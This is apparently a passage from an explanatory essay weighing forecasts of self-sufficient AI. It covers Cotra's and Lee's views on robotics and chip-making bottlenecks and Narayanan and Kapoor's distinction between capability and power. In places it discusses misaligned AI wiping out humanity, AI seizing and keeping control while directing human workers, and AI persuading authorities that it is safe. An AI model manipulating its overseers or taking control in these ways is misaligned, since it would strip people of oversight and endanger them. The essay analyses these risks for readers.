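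Self-sufficiency matters for risk because misaligned AIs that wiped out humanity before reaching it would soon break down themselves. Economic growth plays no part in the definition, but physical and institutional bottlenecks do, because an AI that could run a power grid might not survive if it had never received the robots it needed. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate themselves as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She says that anyone who disagrees has a genuine disagreement with her about the future. At the start of 2026, she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

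Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robots and self-driving cars, does disagree. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median is fifty years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Six years earlier, he had watched small robots deliver lunch on a university campus and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they still haven't spread that widely. He argues that humanoid robots are much harder because they lack the touch and dexterity of human hands, and because a robot that goes back to the factory every week can't replace a body that works for decades. Some knowledge has also never been written down, so he thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind,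 the rest of humanity could take decades to get the factories running again.

Cotra answers that today's robots are held back more by their control systems than by their bodies, so better AI would make existing hardware far more useful. She thinks AI could also pick up a chip worker's unwritten knowledge, because automating that work would be profitable, or learn by trial and error. If she is right, self-sufficiency will follow quickly from progress in AI, whereas if Lee is right, it depends mainly on manufacturing and repair, which would improve slowly even with brilliant AI.

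Lee's bottlenecks offer less protection than they seem to, because an AI that needs people for physical work has a reason to keep them alive but not necessarily to leave them in charge. Lee expects that AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots can replace people, by giving instructions to workers wearing cameras and earpieces. He thinks this would take tens of millions of workers and hopes people wouldn't accept it. Cotra considers it plausible that AI could take over and keep control while still depending on people for physical work.

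### Who decides what AI may do

These arguments all move from what AI could do to what it might bring about, a step Narayanan and Kapoor object to. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. Capability is a property of the AI, but people determine its power by deciding what it can access and what it may do without asking. They say Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" conflates the two. It includes both proving unsolved theorems, which takes capability, and ordering materials and directing experiments, which also takes access that somebody has to grant. They argue that people can keep AI as a tool under human oversight however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to have strong incentives to do so, and they want regulation to reinforce those incentives where necessary.

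This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a point of no return follows automatically once AI reaches some level of ability. It is a weaker answer to Kokotajlo's scenario in which AI persuades the authorities that it is safe, because there the people in charge still make the decision, but the AI influences it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have dealt with persuasion, and with races between companies, in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Cotra's milestone already incorporates their distinction, since AI becomes self-sufficient only if people install it in the mines, factories and power stations, which she expects them to do.

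Their argument also applies to human bottlenecks. Requiring an ethics committee or a regulator to approve each experiment delays growth, but people worried about losing control to AI would see the requirement as a safeguard. Removing it would bring the acceleration closer and give AI more power, so a forecast that assumes its removal is partly a prediction about whether people will be willing to give up that control.

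Society may well keep AI from running medical trials on its own, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But in AI research, where mistakes seem to do less harm and competitors are close behind, people at companies such as Anthropic have already been handing work over to AI quickly.
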